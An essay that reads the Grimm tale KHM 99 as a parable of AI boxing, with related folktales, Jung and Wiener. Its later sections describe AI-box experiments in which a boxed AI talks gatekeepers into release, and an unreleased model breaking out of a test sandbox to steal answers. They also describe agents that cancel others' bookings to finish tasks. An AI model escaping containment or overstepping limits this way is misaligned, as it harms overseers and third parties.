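# The Grimm tale of the spirit in the bottle as a parable of AI boxing

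## The tale and the idea of a boxed AI

"The Spirit in the Glass Bottle" ("Der Geist im Glas") is a folktale collected by the brothers Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm. A poor student finds a bottle under an oak and opens it, releasing a spirit that intends to kill him. He tricks the spirit back inside and corks the bottle, then opens it again in exchange for a reward. The story resembles AI boxing, a proposal in AI safety to isolate a powerful AI so that it can affect the world only through limited communication with people. In both, something powerful is held behind a barrier that someone outside can open. Writers often compare AI to a genie in a bottle, but rarely to the spirit in this tale. How well the comparison holds depends on the details of the plot.

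### The plot

In Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm's *The Spirit in the Glass Bottle*, translated by the folklorist D. L. Ashliman, a woodcutter works from morning until late at night and saves enough to send his only child to university, so that the son can support him when his limbs have grown stiff. The teachers praise the boy, but the savings run out before he finishes, and he has to go home. His father now earns only enough for their daily bread. When the son offers to help him cut cordwood, the father objects that the boy is not used to hard work and that he has only one ax and no money for another. The son tells him to borrow one from the neighbor.

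They set out at daybreak. At noon the father wants to rest and eat, but the son takes his bread and goes to look for birds' nests, although his father calls him a fool and tells him to sit down. He comes to an oak many hundreds of years old, too thick for five men to span, and hears a muffled voice calling, "Let me out." He asks where it is, and the voice answers that it is stuck among the roots. He searches there and finds a glass bottle in a hollow. When he holds it up to the light, he sees something shaped like a frog jumping up and down inside. It calls again, and the son, "thinking no evil," pulls the cork.

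When the woodcutter's son releases the spirit the first time, he knows almost nothing about it. He has asked where the voice is coming from, but not what is speaking or why someone sealed it in a bottle and hid it under a tree.

A spirit rises out of the bottle and within moments stands half as tall as the oak. It tells the student that, as his reward for letting it out, it must break his neck. The student replies that he would have left it in the bottle if it had said so sooner, and that his head will stay in place until he has consulted more people. The spirit dismisses this and says it was shut up for so long as a punishment. It calls itself "the mighty Mercurius" and says, "I must break the neck of whomsoever releases me." The Grimms never explain who imposed the punishment, what it was for, or why the spirit must kill whoever releases it.

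The appeal to other people has failed, so the student says he must first know that the spirit really was in that little bottle, and that it is "the right spirit." If it can get back in, he will believe it, and then it may do what it likes with him. The spirit arrogantly calls this an easy trick, makes itself as thin and short as before, and creeps in through the neck. The student pushes the cork back in and throws the bottle among the roots where he found it. He had no power over the spirit during this exchange. The recapture works because the spirit wants to show off and does not ask itself why a man about to die should care how it fitted into a bottle.

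The spirit now begs to be let out. The student refuses because it has already tried to kill him. It offers him enough to live on for the rest of his days, and he refuses again, saying it would cheat him as it did the first time. This charge is a little unfair, since the spirit had promised him nothing before the first release and only the student has used a trick so far. The spirit tells him that he is giving away his own good fortune, and promises not to harm him and to reward him richly.

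At this the student changes his mind and decides to risk it. He thinks, "Perhaps he will keep his word," and believes that the spirit will not get the better of him in any case, though his only evidence is his earlier success. He asks for no oath and takes no precaution. He also does not ask what has become of the rule about breaking necks, which by the spirit's own account should apply to him again as soon as he touches the cork.

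The second release goes well. The spirit grows to the size of a giant and gives the student a rag that looks like a small bandage. One end heals wounds, and the other turns steel or iron into silver. The spirit chooses the gift without the student making a wish. With the spirit already out of the bottle, the student insists on trying the gift, but he tests only the healing end. He scratches the bark of a tree with his ax and rubs the place with the cloth, and the bark closes. "Now it is all right," he says, and they thank each other and part.

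His father scolds him for running off, and the student promises to make up the work by felling a tree at once. He rubs the ax with the other half of the cloth and swings. The iron has turned to silver, which is soft, and the edge bends. The student complains that his father has given him a bad ax. The Grimms do not say whether he wanted silver or hoped for a sharper blade. His father sees only that he owes the neighbor for a ruined tool and cannot pay, and he grumbles about "students' tricks." The son persuades him to go home, and the father sends him to town to sell the damaged ax for whatever he can get.

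A goldsmith tests the ax, weighs it and values it at 400 talers. He doesn't have that much in cash, so he pays 300 and owes the rest. The neighbor wants one taler and six groschen for his ax, so it is now worth more than three hundred times as much. The student has his father pay the neighbor double, gives the old man 100 talers to live on, and tells him the whole story. He returns to the university with the rest of the money and becomes the most famous doctor in the world, because his cloth can heal every wound. The father's original investment has paid off, though he tried to forbid what made this possible.

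Some modern retellings have a darker ending, in which the student grows greedy, loses the cloth, goes back for another, and ends up inside the bottle himself. The Grimms' text has no such ending.

### Three wordings

The spirit's threat varies between English translations. The German phrase in Textem Verlag's *Der Geist im Glas* is "den Hals brechen," to break the neck, and Ashliman keeps this. Standard Ebooks' *The Spirit in the Bottle* uses Margaret Hunt's older translation, in which the spirit says "strangle." Many readers know the story through Hunt's version, which dates from 1884 (Ashliman, 2012, *Grimms' Fairy Tales in English*). Hunt also calls the hero "the scholar," for the German *Schüler*. Her description of the reward, "a little bag just like a plaster," is hard to picture, but the German word is *Lappen*, a rag.

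Other differences between the translations affect how a reader judges the two characters. The oak in the German is *gefährlich*, dangerous. Hunt writes "dangerous-looking," but Ashliman writes "enormous," which removes the only hint of danger before the student pulls the cork. After the recapture, the German narrator says the spirit was *betrogen*, which Ashliman translates as "deceived" and Hunt as "betrayed." Hunt's word is stronger because betrayal suggests broken trust, and the student had at least told the spirit that it could do as it liked with him once it had shown its trick. A few lines later, the student uses the same German verb when he says the spirit would *betrügen* him if he let it out. Both translators switch to "cheat" there, so English readers can't see that the student is accusing the spirit of what the narrator has just said he did to it.

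### The Grimms and the two numbers

Jacob Grimm (1785–1863) and Wilhelm Grimm (1786–1859) studied law at Marburg, worked for years as librarians in Kassel, and became pioneers in the study of the German language and its early literature. *Grimm Brothers' Home Page* (Ashliman, 1999) dates the start of their folktale collecting to 1806. They published the first volume of their *Kinder- und Hausmärchen* (Children's and Household Tales) in 1812. The second volume, which contains this tale, is dated 1815 but was in print by 1814. In *The Original Folk and Fairy Tales of the Brothers Grimm* (Grimm and Grimm, 2014), Jack Zipes's translation of the first edition, the story is the ninth tale in the second volume and is titled "The Genie in the Glass."

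The usual number for "Der Geist im Glas", KHM 99, comes from a later edition. The collection went through seven editions in the brothers' lifetime, and scholars cite each tale by its place in the last, which appeared in 1857 with 200 numbered tales and ten children's legends. KHM are the initials of the collection's German title.

The texts changed a good deal between the first edition and the seventh, and Zipes attributes some forty years of polishing to Wilhelm. He describes the brothers as scholars who worked mostly at desks and drew mainly on educated friends, colleagues and books. They did not, as many people believe, travel the country taking down stories from peasants. The chapter *The Fairytales of the Brothers Grimm* gives a similar account, in which the informants were largely middle-class, the brothers wrote up summaries and improved them for print, and the published tales sometimes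 combine features of several versions. It would therefore be unwise to treat a single phrase in KHM 99 as rural German folk wisdom. The student's line about consulting more people may come from a storyteller or from Wilhelm.

The sequence of events is more reliable, because other people have told it too. Folklorists classify such recurring plots in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther (ATU) index. Antti Aarne drew up the first version in 1910, Stith Thompson expanded it in 1928 and 1961, and Hans-Jörg Uther rebuilt it in 2004 and updated it in 2024. Each entry, or tale type, has a number, a title and a summary of the plot. *The Grimm Brothers' Children's and Household Tales* (Ashliman, 1998) assigns KHM 99 to type 331, "The Spirit in the Bottle."

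Uther's (2024) *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition* requires that folklorists have documented a plot among at least three ethnic groups or over a long period before it receives a type number. A type number is thus some evidence that the Grimms did not invent the story and that it was not peculiar to Germany. It is much weaker evidence of the story's purpose. Uther warns that a type description can show a tale's changing parts "but not its meanings or functions." Two storytellers can use the same sequence of release, threat and trick to teach opposite lessons.

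People easily confuse KHM 99 with tales in which a wish turns out badly for the person who made it, but the index also usually lists those tales under other numbers. Ashliman puts the Grimms' "The Fisherman and His Wife," in which a woman wishes for too much, under type 555, and "The Poor Man and the Rich Man" under type 750A, "Good Wishes and Foolish Wishes." The danger in KHM 99 comes from releasing the spirit and exists before anyone asks it for anything.

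### AI boxing

People also worry about the release of a boxed AI. LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in the risks of advanced AI, defines AI boxing as any attempt, experiment or proposal to isolate a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world at large, "save for limited communication with its human liaison." Those who propose it hope that an AI with no way to act on the world will do no harm, even if its aims are hostile or indifferent to people. A channel to a person always has to stay open, because a system that cannot answer questions is of no use to anyone.

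The person who can let the AI out is called the gatekeeper. The name comes from the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player plays the AI and tries to talk the other into opening the box.

The LessWrong entry divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether the box can keep the system from reaching the outside world. This is an engineering question that depends on what the machine connects to, what signals can leak out, and whether it might exploit physics unknown to its builders. The second is whether people can trust the gatekeeper not to open the box. A stronger box does not solve this problem, because the gatekeeper can still let the system out. According to the entry, a box is unlikely to hold in the long term, chiefly because a system much cleverer than its gatekeeper might persuade that person to free it, but boxing could add some safety while a better-designed AI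 is under development.

The student under the oak faces only the second question, whether the spirit can persuade him to let it out. The spirit is huge outside the bottle, but inside it cannot break the glass or push out the cork, and can only talk. It gets out twice, both times because the student opens the bottle.

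## Older stories of spirits sealed in and tricked back

The Grimms' note to KHM 99 cites a related story, "Weltlohn" ("The World's Reward"), from Georg von Gaal's collection of Hungarian tales, and their note to KHM 82 connects the trick to other tales in which someone coaxes a devil into a small shape. The most famous related tale is Scheherazade's second main story in the *One Thousand and One Nights*.

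### The fisherman and the jinni

In Sacred-Texts' *The Fisherman and the Jinni*, a poor old man with a wife and three children casts his net only four times a day. One day his first three casts bring up a dead donkey, a pitcher full of dirt, and some broken pottery and glass. Before the fourth he calls on the name of God, and he lands a copper jar whose stopper bears the seal of King Solomon. He is delighted because he can sell the jar. Unlike the student in the Grimm tale, he hears no voice asking to be let out, but he wants to know what is in the jar, so he works the stopper out with his knife.

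Smoke pours out and thickens into an ifrit, a powerful and malevolent kind of jinni, which at first thinks Solomon has come to kill it. The fisherman explains that Solomon has been dead for eighteen centuries. The jinni is overjoyed and tells the fisherman he may choose how to die.

When the fisherman asks what he has done wrong, the jinni tells him its history. It had sinned against Solomon, who shut it in the jar. For the first hundred years it swore to make whoever freed it rich for ever, but nobody came. In the second hundred years it promised great wealth, and after that three wishes. After four hundred years it grew enraged and swore to kill its rescuer, letting him choose only how he would die. If the fisherman's dates are right, that vow is about fourteen centuries old when he opens the jar.

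This history gives the jinni a motive that the spirit in KHM 99 lacks. The jinni would have rewarded a fisherman who freed it in the first century, and it became murderous only later, out of a grudge. The spirit in KHM 99 says only that it must kill, and seems to be following a rule. Perhaps the Grimms' storyteller had forgotten the jinni's vows or had never heard them.

The fisherman pleads for his life without success. He then asks how such a huge creature could have fitted into the jar, and the jinni, eager to show off, shrinks and goes back in. In Bookdome's *The Story Of The Fisherman Continued*, the fisherman replaces the lead stopper and repeats the jinni's own offer back to it: "Choose in what manner of death thou wilt die." He says he will throw the jar into the sea, build a house on the spot, and warn everyone who comes there to fish. The jinni tries to escape, but Solomon's seal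 holds it. The student in the Grimm tale has only a cork, but it holds his spirit just as well. He tosses the bottle back among the roots without considering that someone else might hear the spirit there.

Now the jinni begs, and the fisherman replies with a story. A sage named Duban cures King Yunan of leprosy by having him play polo with a club tipped with medicine. The king is grateful until a vizier points out that a man who can cure him so easily could kill him just as easily. The king resists at first, telling of a ruler who killed his own falcon as it tried to save him from poison, but he eventually condemns Duban. The sage tells him to read from a special book after the execution so that the severed head will speak. The king licks his fingers to turn the pages, finds them blank, and dies because Duban has poisoned the book. The head tells him that God would have spared him if he had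 spared Duban.

The fisherman wants the jinni to recognize itself in the ungrateful king. But his story is an awkward choice for someone who is refusing to open a jar. The vizier is right that the power to heal can also be the power to kill, and the king dies because he acts on that argument. The fisherman avoids the same mistake because Duban had done nothing but good, while the jinni has said it will kill the fisherman.

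The fisherman eventually frees the jinni on stronger terms than the student obtains, because the jinni swears by God to help him and do him no harm. It then kicks the jar into the sea, so it cannot be trapped there again. The terrified fisherman reminds the jinni of its oath, and it keeps its word. It takes him to a pond full of strange fish and tells him to give his catch to the sultan, who rewards him with money. The fish are the people of an enchanted city, whose prince is half man and half stone. The sultan breaks the spell, makes the fisherman's son his treasurer, and marries one of the fisherman's daughters, while the prince marries the other.

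### Paracelsus and the spirit in the fir tree

The student's reward has a closer match in a German legend about Paracelsus, a real physician and alchemist who died in 1541. In World of Tales' *The Legend of Paracelsus*, he is walking through a forest when a voice calls his name from a fir tree, where a small stopper marked with three crosses keeps a spirit shut in the trunk. The spirit begs him to free it, and Paracelsus agrees on condition that it gives him a medicine for all diseases and a tincture that turns whatever it touches to gold. He starts removing the stopper with his penknife only after the spirit accepts.

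A spider crawls out and turns into a tall man, who splits a rock with a hazel twig and takes two small bottles from inside it. The spirit has kept its side of the bargain and has never threatened Paracelsus, but it plans to go to Innsbruck and take revenge on the magician who shut it in the tree. Paracelsus fears for the magician. When they pass the fir again, he asks whether the spirit could really turn back into a spider and creep into the hole. The spirit gladly does so, and Paracelsus hammers in the stopper and cuts three new crosses in it. The spirit stays in the tree, and Paracelsus keeps both bottles and becomes famous.

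Both heroes hear a voice in a forest and find a captive in or under a tree. Both receive one gift that heals and another that makes precious metal, and the healing gift makes each of them famous as a doctor. The spirit's name in KHM 99, Mercurius, also links the tale to alchemy, since alchemists used it for quicksilver. Whoever shaped the Grimms' tale probably knew stories like this one, although such stories could have borrowed from the tale instead.

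The two men differ most in whom they worry about. Paracelsus shuts the spirit in again to protect someone else, when he already has his reward and is in no danger himself. The student never asks where his spirit will go or what it will do to the next person it meets, and nobody in the story hears of it again.

### The ungrateful animal

KHM 99 also shares elements with a family of animal stories, type 155 in the ATU index. In these stories, a person rescues a dangerous animal, the animal prepares to kill its rescuer, and a clever third party gets it back into captivity. *Ingratitude Is the World's Reward* (Ashliman, 1999) gathers twenty examples, from India and Korea to Denmark and the *Gesta Romanorum*, a medieval collection of Latin tales.

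In a version from the *Panchatantra*, an old Indian collection of fables, a Brahman takes pity on a crocodile and carries it in a bag to the Ganges. The crocodile seizes him as he is about to let it go. Accused of ingratitude, it replies that custom allows eating someone who has sustained you. The Brahman insists on putting the case to three impartial judges. A mango tree rules against him, because people enjoy its fruit and shade and then uproot it. An old cow who is no longer useful to her owners agrees. The third judge, a fox, wants to see how the two traveled. The crocodile creeps back into the bag, and the Brahman kills it with a stone.

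The trick in another of these stories is almost the same as the student's. A camel driver saves an adder from a brush fire by holding out a bag on the end of his spear. The adder then says it will sting both him and his camel, and it offers him a choice, much as the jinni does, of which to sting first. A cow and a palm tree take the adder's side. A fox laughs at the account and asks whether "such a large adder" could get into "such a small bag." The adder crawls in to prove it can, and the fox tells the driver to draw the string.

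These stories may explain an odd moment in KHM 99. When the spirit threatens him, the student says that "more persons than one must be consulted about that," in Hunt's translation. The spirit answers, "More persons here, more persons there," and no one is consulted. In the animal stories the same demand comes at the same point, between the threat and the trick, and the last person consulted saves the victim. The student has no fox to help him, so he tricks the spirit himself. His line could be what remains of a scene with judges that an earlier storyteller dropped.

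The wording gives a little more support to the idea that KHM 99 once had judges in it. Gaal's title, "Weltlohn," echoes the German proverb "Undank ist der Welt Lohn" ("Ingratitude is the world's reward"). In the German text from Textem Verlag, the spirit tells the student that he will have his "verdienten Lohn," the reward he has earned, meaning a broken neck. But *Lohn* is an everyday word for pay, so this could be coincidence, and a student might naturally ask for a second opinion. The order of events is better evidence than the vocabulary, but neither proves that the tale had judges.

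The rescuers in these stories usually know the risk they are taking. The camel driver remembers the adder's sting and hesitates. In another Indian version, a Brahman tells a caged tiger that it would probably eat him if he freed it, and agrees only after the tiger swears "with many oaths" to be grateful and serve him as a slave. Once out, the tiger calls him a fool and seizes him. A jackal then pretends to be too stupid to follow what happened, until the tiger loses patience and jumps into the cage to show how it got in.

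Recapture does not always end the danger. In a story from Pakistan, an old man leads a crocodile from a dried-up pond to a full one, and it grabs his leg. A jackal asks to see where the two met, walks them back to the dry pond, and tells the old man to run. But the crocodile is free to leave, and it remembers the way back to the water. It hunts the jackal for the rest of the story and eventually offers a farmer jewels to catch the jackal.

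### How the versions differ

| Version | Who confined the captive, and why | Why it wants to kill | What lures it back | Does anyone free it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KHM 99 | Someone unknown, as a punishment | It says it must | Doubt that it was ever in the bottle | Yes, on a promise |
| The fisherman and the jinni | Solomon, for sinning against him | Anger at waiting so long | Doubt that it could fit in the jar | Yes, on an oath by God |
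| Paracelsus | A magician in Innsbruck, to banish it | Revenge on the magician | A request to see it change shape | No |
| The camel driver and the adder | The driver, to save it from a fire | It says men repay good with evil | Doubt that it could fit in the bag | No |
| The caged tiger | People who trapped it | Hunger | A jackal's pretended confusion | No |

The lure changes least from story to story. In every version in the table, someone pretends not to believe or understand something, and the captive voluntarily goes back in to demonstrate it. No one overpowers or threatens the captive. The trick depends on a captive that cares about being believed, or at least loses patience with a slow listener. It also requires the prison to be intact and nearby, which may be why the jinni gets rid of the jar.

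Captives keep their word in some versions and break it in others. The tiger swears many oaths and breaks them within moments, while the fisherman's jinni swears one and keeps it. The jinni may keep its oath because it has more to fear. It has lived through Solomon's punishment and has just heard a story in which God repays a king for his ingratitude, whereas nobody enforces the tiger's oaths. Of the two second releases in the table, the student's has the weaker security because he has only the spirit's bare word, but it turns out just as well.

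### Where the plot came from

According to Uther's catalogue, ATU 331 is Jewish and Arabian in origin and reached Europe in the Middle Ages. The known literary versions date from the 13th century onward. Ulrich Marzolph and Richard van Leeuwen argue in *The Arabian Nights Encyclopedia* (2004) that these versions derive from legends about King Solomon.

The best evidence for this in the stories themselves is Solomon's part in the fisherman's tale. Solomon, a king of the Hebrew Bible whom Muslims revere as a prophet, is essential to the jinni's account. He is the jailer, his seal holds the stopper in place, and his death is the first news the jinni hears. A storyteller who knew Solomon as a master of spirits would already have had most of the plot. In KHM 99 the spirit's imprisonment is still a punishment, but whoever imposed it is no longer named, as one would expect if the story had traveled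 to a place where people did not tell such legends about Solomon.

This is a reasonable case for where the sealed spirit came from, but a weaker one for where the trick came from. The adder goes back into its bag for the same reason that the jinni goes back into its jar, yet the adder's story has no Solomon and no spirit. It is one of the fables of Bidpai, the name under which the *Panchatantra* tales traveled west. The trick may have moved from animal stories to spirit stories, or the reverse, and people could have thought of it more than once. The date of a written version shows only that the story existed by then.

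The Grimms' storyteller could have learned the plot from a book rather than through a long chain of spoken tales. Antoine Galland began publishing his French translation of the *Nights* in 1704, more than a century before "Der Geist im Glas" appeared in print, and the brothers' educated informants could have read it. The tale could easily combine a plot from the *Nights* with a reward from the Paracelsus legend and a line from the animal stories. No surviving evidence establishes which of these its teller knew.

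## From bottled spirits to thinking machines

The Grimms never explain who shut the spirit in its bottle or what becomes of it after the second release. In the 1940s Carl Jung, the Swiss psychiatrist who founded analytical psychology, took up both questions in his essay "The Spirit Mercurius." The essay opens by retelling the tale (KHM 99), and the Archive for Research in Archetypal Symbolism reproduces this opening in *Spirit Mercurius*. Jung wrote the essay for a symposium on the Greek god Hermes, whom the Romans called Mercurius. He wanted to show that the god had lived on in disguise long after people stopped worshipping him.

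### Jung's reading

Jung treats fairy tales like dreams, as messages from the unconscious about itself. He takes the forest to be the unconscious and the great oak to be the Self, his term for the whole personality, including the parts a person does not know about. The student walks up to the tree with no idea what is under it, and Jung calls him "profoundly unconscious of himself." Jung calls the spirit among the roots the principle of individuation, which makes someone a distinct and complete person.

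A bottle is manufactured, so someone must have put the spirit there on purpose. Jung guesses that an alchemist did it. Alchemists sealed their glass vessels "hermetically," with the sign of Hermes, to isolate the contents from their surroundings. They made the vessels as round as possible to represent the cosmos. Jung sees God behind the alchemist, who was trying to imitate God's work. He thinks this jailer meant well, because people who simply followed their nature would never learn to tell good from evil, and without that distinction they would have no consciousness. On this reading, the spirit was imprisoned for being a pagan god in a Christian country.

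The tale gives some support to the alchemical parts of Jung's reading, since it contains a glass bottle and the name Mercurius. Nothing in the plot suggests that the oak is the Self, and a reader who does not already accept Jung's psychology has little reason to see it there. Jung also assumes that the tale came spontaneously from the unconscious, which is hard to reconcile with the Grimms' bookish sources and Wilhelm's revisions.

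Jung's retelling changes the character of the Grimms' spirit. His spirit cries, "I have had my punishment and I will be revenged!", while the Grimms' spirit mentions the punishment but not revenge. A spirit with a grudge might give it up in return for its freedom, so Jung's version makes the happy ending easier to believe. Jung also leaves out the student's demand to consult other people and the spirit's promise not to harm him. He later writes that Mercurius turns base metal into gold, although the cloth in the tale makes silver.

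Discussing the spirit's second release, Jung compares Mercurius to the devil of other folktales, whom people also trick. Unlike the devil's gold, which turns to horse droppings, the student's silver stays silver, and his cloth keeps healing. Jung concludes that the student bottled the spirit up again "to cure his bad mood and make him tractable," and that this worked well enough for the two to strike a bargain.

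But he also finds it strange that the tale follows the student's career and drops the spirit. He asks what happens when such a god is loose again, and sees no reason to think that captivity has made it good. An alchemist would have regarded the escape as a disaster. Alchemists put magic signs on the stopper and kept the vessel over a very low fire for a long time, and if the spirit got out, they had to start over. The three crosses that Paracelsus cuts in his stopper look like the same precaution, but the student uses a plain cork.

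### Wiener's two kinds of machine

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the image of the bottled spirit to machines a few years later. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and in 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an article on the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) describes why the article did not appear at the time. An editor disliked the first draft, so Wiener wrote a second. The newspaper then asked for the first one back so that it could combine the two, but Wiener was traveling in Mexico and gave up. A scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper found the second draft in MIT's archives in 2012, and the *Times* printed excerpts the next year.

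Wiener gives two warnings in the draft. The first is that machines will do what people ask, which may differ from what people should have asked. He illustrates it with "The Monkey's Paw," a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The second is that giving any independence to a machine that learns from experience also gives it a chance to defy people. Wiener writes that "the genie in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle," and adds that people have no reason to expect genies to be well disposed to them.

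This misdescribes the old stories. The fisherman's jinni and the student's spirit both go back willingly, to prove that they can. Wiener may simply have been using a familiar phrase for something nobody can undo.

Wiener distinguishes two types of machine in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he revised in 1954. He first remarks that children learn from fairy tales that a djinnee in a bottle "had better be left there," then names both types after stories. A Monkey's Paw machine cannot learn, so it follows its instructions to the letter, and people should examine its rules before they let it decide anything. A Bottled Djinnee machine can learn and act on what it has learned, and it is not obliged to make the decisions people would have made or could accept.

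KHM 99 clearly belongs with the Bottled Djinnee. But Wiener was more afraid that some people would use governing machines to control others than that machines would soon break free and take over. In the same chapter, he calls a governing machine imagined by a French priest, Père Dubarle, far too crude to control humanity by itself. He thought a large organization could be a djinnee too, because people who hand their decisions to a corporation or an army give up responsibility just as surely as those who hand them to a computer.

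Wiener later blurred his own distinction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warns that machines may act too fast for people to understand and stop them in time. After 10 to 20 hours of training, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He imagines an owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener compares this to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, and says that many tales assume magic to be "literal-minded." His next example is the fisherman and the genie, although he notes that this genie has vowed to kill the fisherman, who has asked it for nothing.

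Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written one of those checkers programs, replied that a machine is not a genie. This is a fair objection to the idea that a machine could bear people ill will, but it does not address the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener tells the fisherman's story at greater length but stops at the recapture, after which his fisherman "lives happily ever after." He leaves out the second release, which brings the original fisherman his good fortune. He then turns to "The Monkey's Paw" and concludes that all these tales are about magic that grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for."

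Ten years earlier, he had distinguished the djinnee from the paw by its ability to learn, but he now expects learning machines to be literal-minded too. A machine playing a war game, he says, will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmers have included survival in the definition of victory. He argues that the danger is greatest when nobody can inspect a machine's progress until it has finished. He would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

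### Genies and demons as images of AI

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, began the AI-box experiments. He played the AI and persuaded some of the people playing its gatekeepers to let him out. The game closely resembles the student's conversation with the spirit in the bottle, but later writers who compared AI to a spirit mostly drew on other stories.

In *A Demon in a Box?*, the media scholar Shira Chess collects several of these comparisons. In the 2010s the entrepreneur Elon Musk likened the creation of AI to summoning a demon. In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom likened it to "creating a genie," and stressed the importance of getting one's commands right. Musk's image is closer to KHM 99, because a demon is dangerous whatever anyone tells it, while Bostrom's genie is dangerous to people who give it bad instructions. But a person who summons a demon knows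 what he is calling, whereas the student in the tale thinks he is helping someone who is stuck.

A parable on an online forum combines bottled spirits with the danger of a bad wish. A king finds two spirits in a desert cavern, one in a bottle of clear glass and the other in a bottle of opaque, dark green glass. When he touches the green bottle, he has a vision of a queen who wishes for her subjects to be happy, and of a spirit that hooks their faces into permanent smiles. The spirit in the clear bottle understands what people mean. The king decides to wait until he has thought of the right wish. The parable is also a warning about rival kingdoms racing to reach the bottles and rulers who would wish for weapons. But nobody in it worries that a spirit might attack whoever opens its bottle, which is the first thing that happens to the student in the Grimm tale.

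All of these come from people who write about AI for a living or as a serious hobby. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans online through Prolific, about a thousand in each of twelve months, and checked that the sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like," gave a reason, and answered questions about trusting and using AI. The researchers removed answers that seemed to have been written by ChatGPT, leaving 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20.

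The genie group has 498 metaphors, or about 4% of the total. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. Genies alone account for less than 4%, because the group also includes wizards and fortune-tellers. The group's share did not change by a statistically significant amount over the period.

Most people who chose a genie seem to have meant it kindly. Cheng and colleagues scored every metaphor for warmth and competence, and the genie group scored positive on both. People in this group tended to talk about how much AI can do, as if by magic, though one said that a genie "can create positive and negative things." The researchers had asked how AI works, so the answers are weak evidence of what people fear about it. The answers also predate the wide use of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision.

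### The genie coefficient

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan discuss AI agents in two essays from 2026. *AIs as Modern Genies* defines a genie as a creature that "grants a wish exactly as worded," to the wisher's regret. Its examples include King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold, and Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered away. One of its modern examples is an agent that got someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations.

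Their other essay proposes a way to measure such behavior. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, borrow the name from the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Theirs would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They distinguish two ways to go wrong:

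- A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misreads the request. Someone asks for coffee and it buys a coffee plantation.
- A "golem" genie does the right thing but tramples on everyone else. Someone asks for a concert ticket and it poses as millions of buyers to get to the front of the line.

The coefficient does not count simple mistakes or cases in which an outsider tricks the AI. To test a system, Schneier and Raghavan would give it tasks with tempting shortcuts, including some that it cannot complete honestly, and would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also vary how much freedom the surrounding software allows, to learn which limits work. A system should not be able to earn a perfect score by refusing every request or asking endless questions. The essay gives no scores for existing systems, so the coefficient remains a proposal.

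The tests would take place in "a safe, walled-off copy of a real system," which may be hard to provide. Schneier and Raghavan report that in July 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment, and the model broke out onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. They count this as genie behavior because the model was still trying to complete its task. If so, it left its box for much the same reason the other agent canceled the gym reservations.

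The spirit of KHM 99 poses a different danger because it is hostile and understands everything the student says. More careful wording would not have helped him at the first release, whereas Midas's god was free and did as he asked, so confining the god would not have helped Midas. The silver ax is the nearest thing to a literal wish in the tale. The cloth turns the ax to silver, just as the spirit said it would, which ruins the tool but makes the family rich. The spirit's genie coefficient after the second release would be excellent, if anyone could work one out, because the student expects a reward and gets one that works, even though the same spirit had tried to kill him a few minutes earlier.

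### Who benefits from the demon

Chess doubts that the image of a trapped spirit is a good way to think about AI. She begins with a wine cabinet that Kevin Mannis listed on eBay in 2003, with a warning that it held a dybbuk, a malicious spirit of Jewish folklore. The cabinet inspired a Hollywood film and ended up in a museum in Las Vegas. In 2021 Mannis admitted that he had made the story up, but some of the cabinet's owners still insist that it is cursed.

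Her complaint is mostly about who gains from such stories. She argues that talk of a godlike or demonic AI makes the technology sound more powerful than it is and helps companies attract investors. It also draws attention to the struggle between humans and the demon and away from the firms that build the box, which have power over everyone else. She quotes the scholar Damien Patrick Williams, who calls magic that binds people without their consent a curse. Asked whether there is a demon in the box, she says she doesn't know.

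Her argument does more to explain why companies might like the image than to show that the image is false. A firm can profit from frightening stories about a machine that really is dangerous. But her question about who does the binding also applies to KHM 99. The spirit gives the only account of its imprisonment, and the student never learns whether the jailer was protecting other people or serving his own purposes.

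No published work in English or German seems to apply KHM 99 by name to AI. Georg Seeßlen's German essay *Angstlust, Euphorie und Dystopia* (2026) describes thinking machines as the successors of gods, angels and demons, but it takes its examples from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Blade Runner* and mentions neither the Grimms nor a bottle.

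## Where the tale fits AI boxing and where it fails

In the obvious reading of KHM 99 as a story about AI boxing, the student is the gatekeeper, the bottle is the box and the spirit is the AI. These roles fit some of the student's decisions better than others, and one scene fits better with the roles reversed.

### The first release

The student opens the bottle without asking who sealed it or why. Asking might not have helped him much, because only the spirit is there to answer, and it wants to get out. But the bottle itself is evidence that doesn't come from the spirit. Someone sealed a living thing inside it and hid it under an oak, probably for a reason.

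Unlike the student, a gatekeeper usually knows what is in the box, because her colleagues put it there, and why they want it to stay there. The student is more like an engineer who takes over a restricted system years later, finds a limit that nobody has explained, and removes it because it gets in the way of something useful. The engineer also means well, and may not realize that the limit is a form of containment.

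### The recapture

The trick works because the spirit is vain and less shrewd than the student. People who worry about boxing a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any person, assume that it would be neither vain nor easy to fool. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a researcher who says that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully," and many present safety schemes will stop working.

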